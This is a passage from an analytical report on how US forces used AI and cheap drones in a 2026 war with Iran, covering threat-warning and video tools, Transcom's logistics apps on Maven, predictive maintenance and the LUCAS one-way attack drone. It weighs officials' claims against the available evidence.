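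Even a complete list of losses couldn't show whether the warnings saved aircraft, because it would leave out those that turned away in time. The May list would show 25 drones whether the tool had saved five others or none. Good warnings might also encourage commanders to send drones into more dangerous areas, so that total losses rose even though each flight was safer than it would have been without warnings. AFSOC's Reapers did fly into defended airspace, and Conley wrote that they destroyed "hundreds of targets" there.

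The later losses show that any protection the Reapers had was limited. The 45 Reapers lost as of 13 August made up about a quarter of the fleet, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). At most 25 of those were on the May list, although some of the increase may come from late reporting. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the Air Force's chief modernization officer, said in September that the service was going through Reapers "at a rate that is concerning to us".

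A Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million, so simple software would pay for itself by saving one. For the longer term, the Air Force is planning a cheaper drone, which would cost about $10 million without sensors or weapons. The service is prepared to accept that this drone will be less able to survive.

Conley's claim about "a lot of aircraft" is his summary of data that nobody outside the military has seen. AFSOC could make the claim testable, without revealing how it collects intelligence, by publishing how many warnings the tool sent, how many were false, and how often Iran fired into an area after a crew had changed course to avoid it. Comparing flights before and after the tool arrived would be stronger evidence, provided that the routes were equally dangerous. For now, the case for the tool rests on the time it saved, which makes it reasonable to believe that it helped some crews.

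### Tools for video and reports

Conley's second example was software for analysts who watch drone video. He called the programs "agile process exploit and disseminate tools", after the military's term for turning raw recordings into intelligence and passing it on. He described this work as very labour-intensive, and said AI now let analysts share information across the intelligence community "in seconds rather than what could take hours".

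He didn't say which part of the work the AI did. It might have found vehicles in the video, drafted the report or sent the finished report to the right people. His figure covers only the sending, so it doesn't show that analysts understood the footage any faster.

Conley made a bigger claim in his written statement, which described an intelligence platform that AFSOC developed and that several services now use to process video. He wrote that by combining AI with trained people, the platform cut the time "from detection to engagement from hours to seconds". This is probably the software he had in mind at the hearing. His spoken claim, which was about sharing information, is easier to believe. Engaging a target means attacking it, and an attack within seconds of detection would leave almost no time for a person to check the target.

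US forces' use of the video tools against Iran is also less certain. Conley tied the cockpit tool directly to the war but called the video tools only a "real-world" example, and he didn't mention Iran in the passage on the platform in his written statement. US forces probably did use the video tools in the war, since AFSOC's drones were flying there and the platform handles drone video.

Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who leads the Army's special operations forces, was more cautious at the same hearing. His command's main use of AI was predicting when helicopters would need maintenance. On the battlefield, he said, the command was "really looking to employ" AI first in processing surveillance, mainly for "screening out" material so that people had less to go through. An analyst may never notice what the software left out, as with a language model's summaries.

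### Air Force tests with faulty answers

Seck's article linked Conley's remarks on video to a report by The War Zone about Air Force tests in which AI gave bad answers. The tests were of different software doing a different job, though a reader could easily conclude that AFSOC's tools had failed them.

The Air Force held the experiment, called DASH-2, in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that matched a target with a suitable aircraft and weapon. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said some of the software's options wouldn't have worked, such as using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

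The War Zone's headline called such errors hallucinations, but Claude's example is closer to an oversight because the software ignored the weather and didn't invent a fact. An official account, Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, was more positive, putting the software's accuracy "on par with human performance." It said that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. To keep up, staff would have to check more than one solution every second.

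The results were better in the next round, DASH-3, in September 2025. Of the best tool's plans, 97 percent were viable, against 48 percent for the human teams, and Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said his staff had seen no hallucinations. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) said the comparison favoured the machines because the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure, with about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them.

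Ohlund said in January 2026, the month before the war began, that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. All six worked with unclassified stand-ins for real military data. DefenseScoop described a later series of tests, which again dealt with managing a battle and not with video or intelligence reports.

The experiments therefore provide no error rate for AFSOC's software. They do suggest a possible source of errors, since the best result depended on people carefully preparing the data in advance. A tool that sends warnings within three seconds has to use intelligence as it arrives, which leaves no time for people to prepare it.

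## Software for planning transport and supply

US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops, as well as weapons, fuel and other cargo, for the whole American military and takes sick and wounded service members to hospital. At the start of the Iran war, it seated data specialists beside the staff in its operations centre, and within two weeks they had built about 33 small software tools. One read diplomatic messages and another summarised the day's flights and cargo. Transcom's officials say the tools saved hours of staff work, which is a more modest and believable claim than those made about targeting or saved aircraft.

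### What the war disrupted

*Statement of General Randall Reed*, the Transcom commander's written testimony to the Senate on 12 March, states that more than 85 percent of US combat power is in the continental United States (Reed, 2026). Most of what American forces use in the Middle East therefore has to cross an ocean. Transcom runs the military's large cargo planes, refuelling tankers and cargo ships, as well as the road and rail transport that gets equipment to port. It also hires commercial airlines and shipping companies, and Congress has put it in charge of delivering bulk fuel worldwide.

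Iran's attacks on shipping near the Strait of Hormuz and on American bases disrupted this network. Robert Hein, director of maritime operations at Military Sealift Command, Transcom's shipping arm, said the Navy had in effect lost the logistics hub it had relied on for 25 years. He compared the hub to "the parking lot of a giant gas station", according to *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics* (Taylor, 2026). Hein's command replaced it with what he called a "tanker treadmill", in which commercial tankers continuously sail in and out of the area and refuel the Navy's supply ships at sea. This takes more planning than a fixed depot because each tanker has to arrive before the previous one runs out.

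Transcom rerouted aircraft and cargo through other ports and airfields and stored its fuel at more sites, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify*. Reed told reporters in April that information technology and "some 'smart' systems of various kinds" helped his staff see what was happening and develop options faster.

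Some of the obstacles were political, because a military aircraft needs a government's permission to land in its territory or fly over it. On 30 March, Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, said that Spain did not allow its bases or airspace to be used for "any actions related to the war in Iran", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Spanish bases at Rota and Morón are usually among the busiest US bases in Europe, and aircraft often stop there on their way elsewhere, according to The Aviationist (2026). About 15 American tankers had to move from Spain to France and Germany, UNITED24 Media reported. This mattered for cargo as well as bombers. OSW (2026), a Warsaw think tank, had pointed out that tankers in Europe let transport planes deliver spare parts and ammunition to the Middle East efficiently.

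### Thirty-three apps in two weeks

The specialists came from Transcom's in-house analysis centre. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, that they normally worked in a different building and received requests by email. When the war began, Transcom's leaders moved them onto the operations floor for the first time, where they could follow American troop movements and both sides' attacks on the same screens as everyone else. Staff brought them problems, and Samuelson gave them 24 hours to produce a first working version of each tool, which they then improved as users commented on it.

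The team built the apps on the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that CENTCOM used for targeting, but the apps did not choose targets. Transcom had adopted Maven years earlier to bring its data together, and Samuelson called the software "the most powerful tool" available for the job.

Maven's appeal lies in its ontology, Palantir's term for a layer of software that connects records to the real things they describe. An aircraft's position, schedule and cargo list may come from three databases, but an ontology can attach them all to one entry for that aircraft. Someone building an app to find late cargo can start from that entry without first connecting the databases. This probably explains much of how the team could meet a 24-hour deadline.

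By September, Maven was also supporting readiness and budgeting work across the Pentagon, according to Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Figures for Maven's total users or language model traffic may therefore include logistics and budget work as well as targeting.

The number 33 is a poor measure of how much AI was involved. Vincent described the team's output as apps and dashboards, and a dashboard that shows cargo flights on a map may need no AI. The number also counts everything the team made, whether or not anyone kept using it. Some of the prototypes were still in use in November, but it isn't clear how many or which ones. Abandoning a prototype isn't necessarily a failure, since an app for working around one closed port has no purpose once the port reopens.

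A one-day deadline leaves little time for testing, so the first users of each app were in effect its testers. This is reasonable for a dashboard if staff know it is a draft. It is riskier for an app that writes fluent summaries, because a draft summary looks the same as a finished one.

### Searching the State Department's cables

From the start of the war, Transcom's political adviser had to work out what a large number of cables, the formal messages between American embassies and the State Department, meant for transport. According to Samuelson, the specialists quickly built a tool that picked out incoming cables likely to affect Transcom, such as those about access to bases or restrictions on overflight. It summarised these cables, wrote reports and answered questions from staff, who would otherwise have had to sift through hundreds of pages.

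This sounds like a language model combined with a search function, a pairing Reed told the Senate his command was already using. If so, the model was probably Claude, the only one CSIS had found in Maven at that point.

A serious mistake is most likely at the selection step. For example, the tool could easily miss a cable about a quarrel inside a governing coalition because it never mentions aircraft, even though the cable might be the first sign that the country is about to close its airspace.

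Summaries can also omit conditions. Spain rejected all flight plans connected with the Iran campaign but still allowed logistical support for the 80,000 American troops in Europe, according to UNITED24 Media. A planner who read only the summary "Spain closes its airspace to US military flights" would be right to avoid Spain when sending engine parts to the Gulf, but could also send parts bound for a base in Germany on an unnecessary detour.

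TRT World reported that Italy's treaty with the United States covers regular and logistical flights, and that Italy turned down some American aircraft because checks showed their flights were neither. Italian authorities received the flight plan after the aircraft had taken off.

The tool would also have had to distinguish new decisions from old ones. The Aviationist judged that Spain's announcement on 30 March, which looked like a new ban, confirmed a policy ministers already had. Robles said the American military had known about it "from the very beginning". If the tool had reported the announcement as a new restriction, planners might have worked on flights they had already rerouted.

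Planners would catch some of these errors before they did much harm. They generally have to apply for diplomatic clearance for a military flight, so a country that the tool had wrongly marked as open would refuse. The planners would lose only time, unless the refusal came as late as Italy's did. A country wrongly marked as closed is harder to catch, because planners would not apply to it.

There is no known figure for how many important cables the tool missed, or known account of how the political adviser's office checked the tool's summaries. The number of missed cables would be fairly easy to measure for a single week: someone could read all the cables in full, list the important ones and compare that list with the tool's.

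### A day's movements in 15 seconds

The team then connected the cable tool to the data that Transcom had loaded into Maven, including when planes were moving and where cargo was going. The bot, as Samuelson called it, processed this data over each 24-hour period. Reed could ask each morning what had happened in the past day and, in about 15 seconds, get a summary of the command's movements and how many of them were late. "That used to take a team of probably four to five people hours," Samuelson told Vincent.

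If "hours" means three, the old method took 12 to 15 hours of labour a day. The 15 seconds isn't quite comparable, because it covers only the time between Reed's question and the answer. The bot had been processing data since the previous morning, and someone or something had to enter that data. If an officer checks the summary before Reed relies on it, that time should count too. The saving was probably still large, since the old method would have required much of the same data entry.

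Language models can miscount items in a long list, so the count of late flights could be wrong. It is safer to have an ordinary database query count the flights and use the model only to word the result. Samuelson's description fits either design.

"Late" also needs a definition. Suppose a cargo plane leaves Delaware six hours behind schedule, receives a new arrival time and meets it. It is late by the original plan but on time by the new one. A commander who doesn't know which plan the software uses could think deliveries are going much better than they are.

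Missing data may be the hardest problem to notice. If an airfield under missile attack stops recording arrivals, the software might report 20 planes as late when they have landed, or leave them out. Analysts who compiled the figures by hand would probably have found the gap odd and phoned the airfield.

As with the cable tool, no accuracy figure is known. Transcom could produce one more easily than AFSOC could for its threat warnings, because arrival times are recorded. The command could compare a month of morning summaries with its flight logs and count the mistakes.

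A wrong number in a morning briefing does limited damage, at least while people still decide what to move and where, but Reed has more ambitious plans. At a conference in September, he said that AI could randomise supply routes, because an enemy with its own AI can study regular deliveries and predict them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). Routes chosen to surprise the enemy will often be longer or slower than the best ones.

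Reed also warned that adversaries might manipulate the algorithms and lead planners into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". He said the remaining problems included shortages of data and computing power, and flawed synthetic data, the artificial data developers use when they lack real records. Reed was talking about what AI could do for Transcom, so his remarks aren't evidence that software chose routes during the Iran war.

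### Predicting when aircraft parts will fail

When NPR asked Lauren Kahn how the military was using AI in the war, one of her first examples was maintenance: "When do we need to update a plane?" Mechanics traditionally replace a part such as a pump after a set number of flight hours, so they throw away some pumps that still work, while others break before they are due for replacement.

Predictive maintenance software is designed to assess each aircraft part by its condition. Sensors on the aircraft record temperature, pressure and vibration, and maintenance records show when earlier parts of the same type failed. A model trained on both looks for patterns that tended to come before a failure, such as vibration that grows slowly over 30 flights. It compares these patterns with the latest readings from each aircraft and estimates how likely the part is to fail within, say, the next 50 flight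 hours. If the estimate is high enough, mechanics inspect or replace the part.

Failures are rare, so even good software produces many false alarms. Suppose an air force has 1,000 pumps and ten of them will fail in the next 50 flight hours. The software catches eight of the ten but also flags 5 percent of the healthy pumps, which is about 50. Mechanics would have to inspect about 58 pumps, and only about one in seven would be about to fail. The inspections may still be worthwhile if each takes 20 minutes and a failure ends a mission. If each alarm grounds an aircraft for a day, the software could do more harm than good.

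Wear on aircraft parts is harder to predict in war because crews fly more often and carry heavier loads, sometimes in more heat and dust than at home. A model trained on peacetime flights may therefore misjudge how fast parts wear out. Even a correct prediction is of little use if there is no spare part nearby.

The Iran war certainly put a strain on maintenance. Brest (2026), in *The cost of the Iran war for the Air Force*, reported in June that the service's maintenance work would be at full throttle after the war. An Air Force officer's paper called *From Parts to Sorties* used the campaign to study how often parts failed, how long replacements took to arrive and where supply got stuck. The paper's author, Rodrigues, wanted supply data to feed directly into air planning so that commanders don't plan more flights than their stocks can support, according to the summary in Air University's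 *Epic Fury*. (The summary begins by saying that the paper "addresses the prompt", so a language model probably wrote it.)

None of this shows that US forces used predictive software in the war. Kahn gave no example from Iran. Lieutenant General Ferguson, whose Army command uses AI to predict helicopter maintenance, didn't connect that work to the campaign, and Air University's summary mentions no such software. Units that already had these tools very likely kept using them when the bombing began. It is unknown whether the predictions kept any extra aircraft flying.

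### What planners still lacked

In July 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Kahn works, published *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military planning jobs that AI could speed up but mostly hadn't yet. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) noted that 20 people in an Army corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They looked for similar gains in ammunition supply and the planning of air strikes. The tools they proposed did not exist, so the benefits they described are forecasts.

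In the ammunition case, staff estimate how much each Army artillery unit will fire, find out how much it has left, place an order and plan the delivery. Maven already holds the target lists needed for the estimate. To find out what is left, staff rely on units' stock reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. They put the order together by hand, and to plan the delivery they need to know which trucks, drivers and roads are available. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggested adding all this information to Maven, which could then keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve, and could produce a delivery plan within minutes.

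The study's other case, planning air strikes, is closer to the Iran campaign, which relied mainly on aircraft and ships. Planning a day of strikes takes 72 hours under a timetable that dates from the Vietnam War.

| Hours before the day's flights | What staff do | What software might do |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into objectives | Not covered in the study |
| 60 to 36 | Choose and rank targets | Keep one shared, current list |
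| 48 to 18 | Match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers | Gather the information and draft a schedule |
| 18 to 12 | Write orders, with call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Generate the documents for people to review |

Much of this work still happens in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters can end up with different versions. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another is using an old copy, the building may stay on the second headquarters' target list.

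Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco thought software was best suited to drafting the schedule, which resembles the problem FedEx and UPS solve every day with packages and vans. They estimated that software could cut this part from 12 to 18 hours to a few hours, including human review. Choosing a weapon for each target and planning the attack would still need experienced people.

Commanders can already strike some targets at short notice, but the study called their number "quite limited" because only a few aircraft stay on call for them. That is hard to reconcile with General Caine's figures for Iran, where about 4,000 of 13,000 targets, or more than 100 a day, appeared after aircraft had taken off. CENTCOM may have kept far more aircraft available than usual, or the Pentagon may use the word "dynamic" for a wider range of targets than the study does. The 72-hour timetable seems to have been less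 of a constraint in Iran than the study would suggest.

In both cases Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle was getting the data, since companies already use software that solves very similar problems. They gave the example of a target that requires four long-range missiles. The software finds a squadron with two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots who are free to fly. But the squadron keeps the records of which pilots are qualified to fire that missile in its own files, so someone has to ask.

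Units hold on to such records because they worry that outsiders will misread the data or find mistakes in it. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing 20 years ago, and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it in January 2026. The study found real progress in sharing intelligence and the location of friendly forces, but little in sharing everyday facts such as where spare parts are or which drivers are available.

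Transcom's specialists could work so fast partly because their flight and cargo data were already in Maven and they sat next to the people who would use the apps, much as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommended for other headquarters. Their study also listed ARTIV, an AI tool meant to speed up complex airlift planning for Air Mobility Command, which is part of Transcom. As far as they could tell, ARTIV was not yet connected to live data in the centres that run air operations.

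They also warned that people tend to trust a computer's answer too readily, and may stop cross-checking information if they assume the software has already done it. Leaders who see a job finished in seconds may also cut the staff who used to do it, which leaves the organisation worse off when the software fails. If that happened at Transcom, the command would have to find four or five people who still remember how to put together the general's morning summary by hand.

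## LUCAS one-way attack drones

LUCAS, short for Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is an American drone about ten feet long that can fly several hundred miles and destroys itself when it hits its target. It is a copy of Iran's Shahed-136, and US forces fired it at Iran on the first day of the war. Within a week, Admiral Cooper called it "indispensable". Officials have talked freely about its price but have released very little about how many US forces fired, what they hit, or whether AI helped guide them.

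### From a captured Shahed to combat

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities under President Biden, said that the United States obtained a Shahed in early 2024 and that the idea of copying it reached him that May. The American military had spent decades buying small numbers of the best weapons available, so nobody had budgeted for a cheap, less capable one. Horowitz told Altman (2026), in *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon*, that his office had to find tens of millions of dollars and win over the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks.

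SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, makes LUCAS. The drone went on display in the Pentagon's courtyard in July 2025, according to Deccan Herald's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast tracked Pentagon procurement* (2026). The government owns the design, so it can hire other manufacturers to build it. The U.S. Army, which tested LUCAS at its Yuma Proving Ground, likened this plan to the Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built by the thousand in the Second World War. The drone's warhead did not yet exist at that point.

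CENTCOM announced Task Force Scorpion Strike on 3 December in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). Led by special operations staff, it was the first American squadron of one-way attack drones in the region. On 16 December, the crew of USS Santa Barbara launched a LUCAS in the Gulf, the drone's first launch from a ship at sea, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea* (2025).

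The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026) reported that the task force launched its drones at Iran from the ground on 28 February. CENTCOM paired them with Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026). The command said its forces had used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time "in history". Futurism mentioned in passing that the US military had already used LUCAS in the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but CENTCOM has not confirmed that use.

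Lorin Selby, a retired rear admiral, told Aerospace America that the seven months between the drone's public unveiling and its use in combat "should stop every acquisition reformer in their tracks". Even counting from May 2024, when Horowitz first considered the idea, the drone reached combat in 21 months, which is quick for a new weapon.

### Range and payload

SpektreWorks has not published detailed specifications for LUCAS. Most of the figures quoted for it are for the FLM 136, a Shahed-like target drone that the company makes for air defence practice. According to *SpektreWorks LUCAS* (Parsch, 2025), LUCAS is most likely an armed FLM 136, so its performance may be similar. The War Zone warned that the figures might not apply to the version in service.

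The FLM 136 cruises at 74 knots (85 miles per hour) and can fly for six hours. The War Zone put its maximum range at 444 miles, while *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) gives "around 500 miles". These may be the same figure in different units, since six hours at 74 knots is 444 nautical miles, or 511 statute miles. Parsch lists a more cautious "over 650 km", or about 400 miles.

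The FLM 136 target drone can carry 40 pounds besides its fuel. Aerospace America reported that LUCAS typically carries about 18 kilograms (40 pounds) of explosives, but this may be the FLM 136 payload figure. If so, LUCAS carries less explosive than reported, because the warhead's casing and fuse take up part of the payload. The Shahed-136 carries an 88-pound warhead up to about 1,240 miles, according to US Army training data quoted by The War Zone. The American copy therefore has roughly half the payload and less than half the range.

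### Why sources disagree on the price

In December 2025, CENTCOM spokesman Captain Hawkins said each drone cost about $35,000, and most reports repeat his figure. In early March, DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’* gave a range of $10,000 to $55,000 for the LUCAS family. Differences in equipment probably explain some of that range, since the drone can carry different payloads and radios.

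Ordinary radio signals can't reach a low-flying drone beyond the horizon, so some LUCAS drones carry a terminal for SpaceX's Starlink network or its military counterpart, Starshield. David Jeans of Reuters reported in May that the Pentagon at first paid about $30,000 per drone and $5,000 per terminal for the connection. Within weeks of the first strikes, SpaceX argued that the drones were using a $25,000-a-month service meant for aircraft. Pentagon officials objected that a LUCAS needs the connection for only minutes or hours, but they agreed to pay.

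Each drone flies only once, so the monthly fee is effectively a charge per launch. The War Zone's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* (2026) added the fee to the drone's usual price and got a total of about $60,000. Jeans cited Pentagon documents and unnamed sources in the Reuters story. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the story's claims "simply not based in reality" but gave no other figures.

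Horowitz's comparison implies a price about half of what Hawkins said. He estimated that the money for 400 Tomahawks would buy 46,000 LUCAS drones, or 115 for each missile. At $2 million per Tomahawk, each drone would cost about $17,000.

### What the drone does by itself

The simplest version of LUCAS can follow a preset route, as a Shahed does, without a satellite link or AI. Early Shaheds used GPS and inertial navigation, in which sensors measure each turn and change of speed so that a computer can calculate the drone's position. Inertial navigation still works when an enemy jams GPS, though small errors add up over a long flight.

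Photographs that the Pentagon released in December 2025 also show a second version, with an antenna on its back and what looks like a swivelling camera in its nose. An operator could steer this version from far away and chase a moving target, according to The War Zone's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities*. A video from early March appears to show a nearly intact LUCAS in Iraq with its satellite terminal hanging from a cable, so US forces probably used this version in the war.

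CENTCOM described LUCAS as "designed to operate autonomously", and an unnamed US official told The War Zone that its features allowed "autonomous coordination" and suited it to swarm tactics. A drone with a camera and satellite terminal could lead several plain ones, which would communicate with it over short-range radio. Ten drones with one terminal among them would cost about $375,000, compared with $600,000 if each had its own. In a true swarm, the drones would also divide up the targets and adjust the plan when one of them was shot down.

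Brett Velicovich, a former military drone operator who now owns a drone company, told Aerospace America that LUCAS drones generally fly in swarms of four to ten. But drones that follow preset routes are a salvo, not a swarm, even if they arrive together. A source told Reuters that the startup Noda supplies software that lets one person control several drones, but controlling them this way doesn't make them a swarm either.

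In May 2026, after the heavy bombing had ended, the Pentagon chose Shield AI to put its Hivemind program on LUCAS so that one operator could supervise a whole swarm. A demonstration was due in the autumn, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026). The drones used against Iran had flown without "AI pilots", according to Newdick's *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* (2026). This fits Steven Feldstein's view that the AI-assisted drones seen in Ukraine had not reached the battlefield in Iran. The LUCAS drones could still have had some smaller AI function, such as a navigation aid.

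The Pentagon has not publicly clarified what role, if any, AI plays in LUCAS. At a Senate hearing in early March, members pressed Major General Steve Marks, director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, on how the drone uses AI, and he said he would have to answer in a classified setting. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that "with its AI" the drone can finish its route when jammed and carry out a strike without human oversight. A Shahed can do the same on a preset course, so this ability does not prove that LUCAS uses AI.

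Lauren Kahn, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told the newspaper that LUCAS "is not an autonomous weapon system", although some of its functions are autonomous. She considered its ability to stay on course under jamming a narrow function, similar to the autonomous modes that the Patriot missile battery and the Navy's Aegis combat system have had for decades.

No public evidence shows that AI on a LUCAS chose or recognised a target in Iran. Software could search the camera's images for a missile launcher, for example, but a camera is just as useful to a human operator. The War Zone also speculated about a version that would circle until an enemy radar switched on and then home in on its signal. Such a drone would pick its own target, possibly using only a radio receiver, but the Pentagon's photographs show no sign of this version. Shield AI's president, Brandon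 Tseng, said that even with Hivemind, a person would always make the decision to use lethal force.

### How many, and what they hit

Cooper said in a video on 3 March that Task Force Scorpion Strike had launched "countless one-way attack drones". CENTCOM declined to give Aerospace America any details, and Hawkins would not tell DefenseScoop how many drones it had fired or how many it had left.

On 17 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, suggested a far smaller number. "They're in the dozens," he said in DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut*. He said LUCAS was not in full-rate production, so "we shipped what we had". He may have meant the stock left after more than two weeks of war, so the total could have been higher. But it can't have been enormous, because the production contract SpektreWorks received in the 2025 fiscal year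 was worth $30 million. At $35,000 each, that would pay for about 860 drones if all the money went on finished aircraft.

Jeans reported that the Pentagon was considering more than 3,500 new Starshield subscriptions, of which only 100 were at the aircraft rate that SpaceX wanted to charge for LUCAS. That would be enough for 100 drones with their own Starshield link, although basic versions could fly without one.

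US forces launched more drones on the night of 6 April, just before the ceasefire. Hawkins confirmed that LUCAS was among them but did not say how many. The next day, Cooper said that "hundreds of U.S. drones" were taking part in the campaign. He was counting every kind of American drone in the air, on the ground, at sea and underwater, not just LUCAS, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says ‘hundreds’ of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war* (2026).

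On 12 July CENTCOM used aerial one-way attack drones alongside explosive sea drones but did not specify the type or number, according to Egypt Independent's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026). The aerial drones were probably LUCAS. In August CENTCOM (2026) announced Task Force Falcon Strike, a successor to Scorpion Strike that it hopes regional partners will join. Cooper cited Scorpion Strike's "success" but again gave no figures.

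There is even less evidence about results. *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As “Indispensable” By U.S. Admiral* (Altman, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked what LUCAS had been used against, Cooper replied, "Good ones". Michael said the drones "work very well so far" but wouldn't discuss their targets. Velicovich's informed guess was that they had probably struck Iranian drone factories and other weapons plants. CENTCOM listed command posts, air defences, launch sites and airfields as targets of the opening attack, but that list covers every weapon used that day.

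Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine officer and author of a book on drone warfare, told Aerospace America that it was "too early to determine the effectiveness of LUCAS" from public reporting. CENTCOM appears not to have released a damage assessment since then. In May, Cooper said the command was looking at lessons from its use of the drones, according to Defense Daily. If the video of the drone found in Iraq is genuine, that drone evidently did not reach a target in Iran.

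### Price compared with a Tomahawk

A current Tomahawk costs about $2 million to $2.5 million, according to The War Zone. Its warhead is usually described as in the 1,000-pound class, and the table uses that round number. For both weapons, the warhead weight includes some metal as well as explosive.

| | LUCAS | LUCAS with satellite link | Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $35,000 | $60,000 | $2 million to $2.5 million |
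| Payload or warhead | 40 lb | 40 lb | about 1,000 lb |
| Price per pound | $875 | $1,500 | $2,000 to $2,500 |
| Number for the price of one Tomahawk | 57 to 71 | 33 to 41 | 1 |

A Tomahawk costs at least 57 times as much as a basic LUCAS but carries 25 times the weight, so it costs less than three times as much per pound carried. Including the satellite fee makes the difference even smaller.

Even that advantage depends on how many drones get through. Horowitz called LUCAS accurate but "pretty easy to shoot down". If every Tomahawk reached its target and fewer than about 40 percent of basic LUCAS drones did, the Tomahawk would deliver explosive more cheaply per pound. For drones with a satellite link, the break-even point is between 60 and 75 percent. The share that got through Iran's defences is unknown, but it was probably higher later in the war, after US and Israeli aircraft had destroyed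 many of those defences.

Equal weights of explosive also don't always do equal damage, since twenty-five small explosions on a concrete bunker do less than one large explosion inside it. "You don't send LUCAS after a hardened bunker," Selby said. "You send it after the radar protecting the bunker", or after a fuel depot. A Tomahawk's warhead is much larger than needed to destroy a radar dish, so price per weapon is the better measure for such targets. The price of one missile would buy enough drones to attack dozens of separate sites.

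A LUCAS is also much slower than a Tomahawk. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 550 miles per hour and would cover 400 miles in about 45 minutes, while a LUCAS would need almost five hours at the FLM 136's cruising speed. That makes it better suited to fixed targets such as fuel depots than to mobile missile launchers, which may have moved by the time it arrives. Its slow flight also gives defenders more time to see it and shoot at it.

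A drone that Iran shot down may still have been useful. Horowitz suggested sending LUCAS ahead of more advanced weapons to trick the defences and clear a path. A battery that fires at a $35,000 drone has one fewer missile for the Tomahawk behind it, and may give away its position by switching on its radar. Price per weapon and price per pound don't measure that benefit.

Once American aircraft could operate over much of Iran, the alternative to LUCAS was often a satellite-guided bomb rather than a Tomahawk. These bombs also cost tens of thousands of dollars and can carry far more explosive, but a pilot has to fly within range to drop them.

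### Effect on the cost of long-range strikes

The argument that LUCAS changed the economics of long-range strikes is mainly about supply. The United States uses up advanced missiles much faster than it can replace them. Horowitz said companies could build LUCAS with modified commercial manufacturing, and he wanted the military to have tens or hundreds of thousands of such weapons alongside its Tomahawks. Using the drones against lightly protected targets saves better weapons for harder targets, but in his view LUCAS can't replace the Tomahawk.

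Cooper's remark about "the other side of this cost curve" is weak evidence of savings from LUCAS. The Washington Times reported his view as being that cheap drones would put the United States there. But in Altman's account of the same remarks, Cooper was answering a question about interceptors, and his example was shooting down $100,000 drones with $10,000 weapons.

On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to mass-produce LUCAS. The department also plans to spend nearly $55 billion on drones and autonomy in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Breaking Defense (2026), but that sum covers many programmes and doesn't show how many LUCAS drones it will buy.

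The drone's direct effect on this war was probably small. If US forces fired 100 and each destroyed a different target, LUCAS would account for less than 1 percent of the more than 13,000 targets in the 38-day campaign. Five hundred such hits would account for less than 4 percent. A hundred drones would have carried a total of 4,000 pounds, the weight of two large bombs. A few well-timed hits on radars in the first hours could have mattered more, despite their small number, but nobody has shown that this happened. Alexander Downes, a security scholar at George Washington University, told Aerospace America that LUCAS "simply gives the U.S. a capability that its adversaries had already developed".

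AI seems to have contributed even less to the savings so far, since LUCAS owes its low price to a small piston engine, a light airframe and a modest payload. Tseng argues that better software will make such drones economical. If it takes 20 of them to destroy one target, the basic drones alone cost $700,000. He told Newdick that Shield AI's software had raised the hit rate of attack drones in Ukraine from one in ten to "10 out of 10". Tseng is selling that software, and the strikes on Iran provide no evidence for or against his claim, because the drones used there flew without it.

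## Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles

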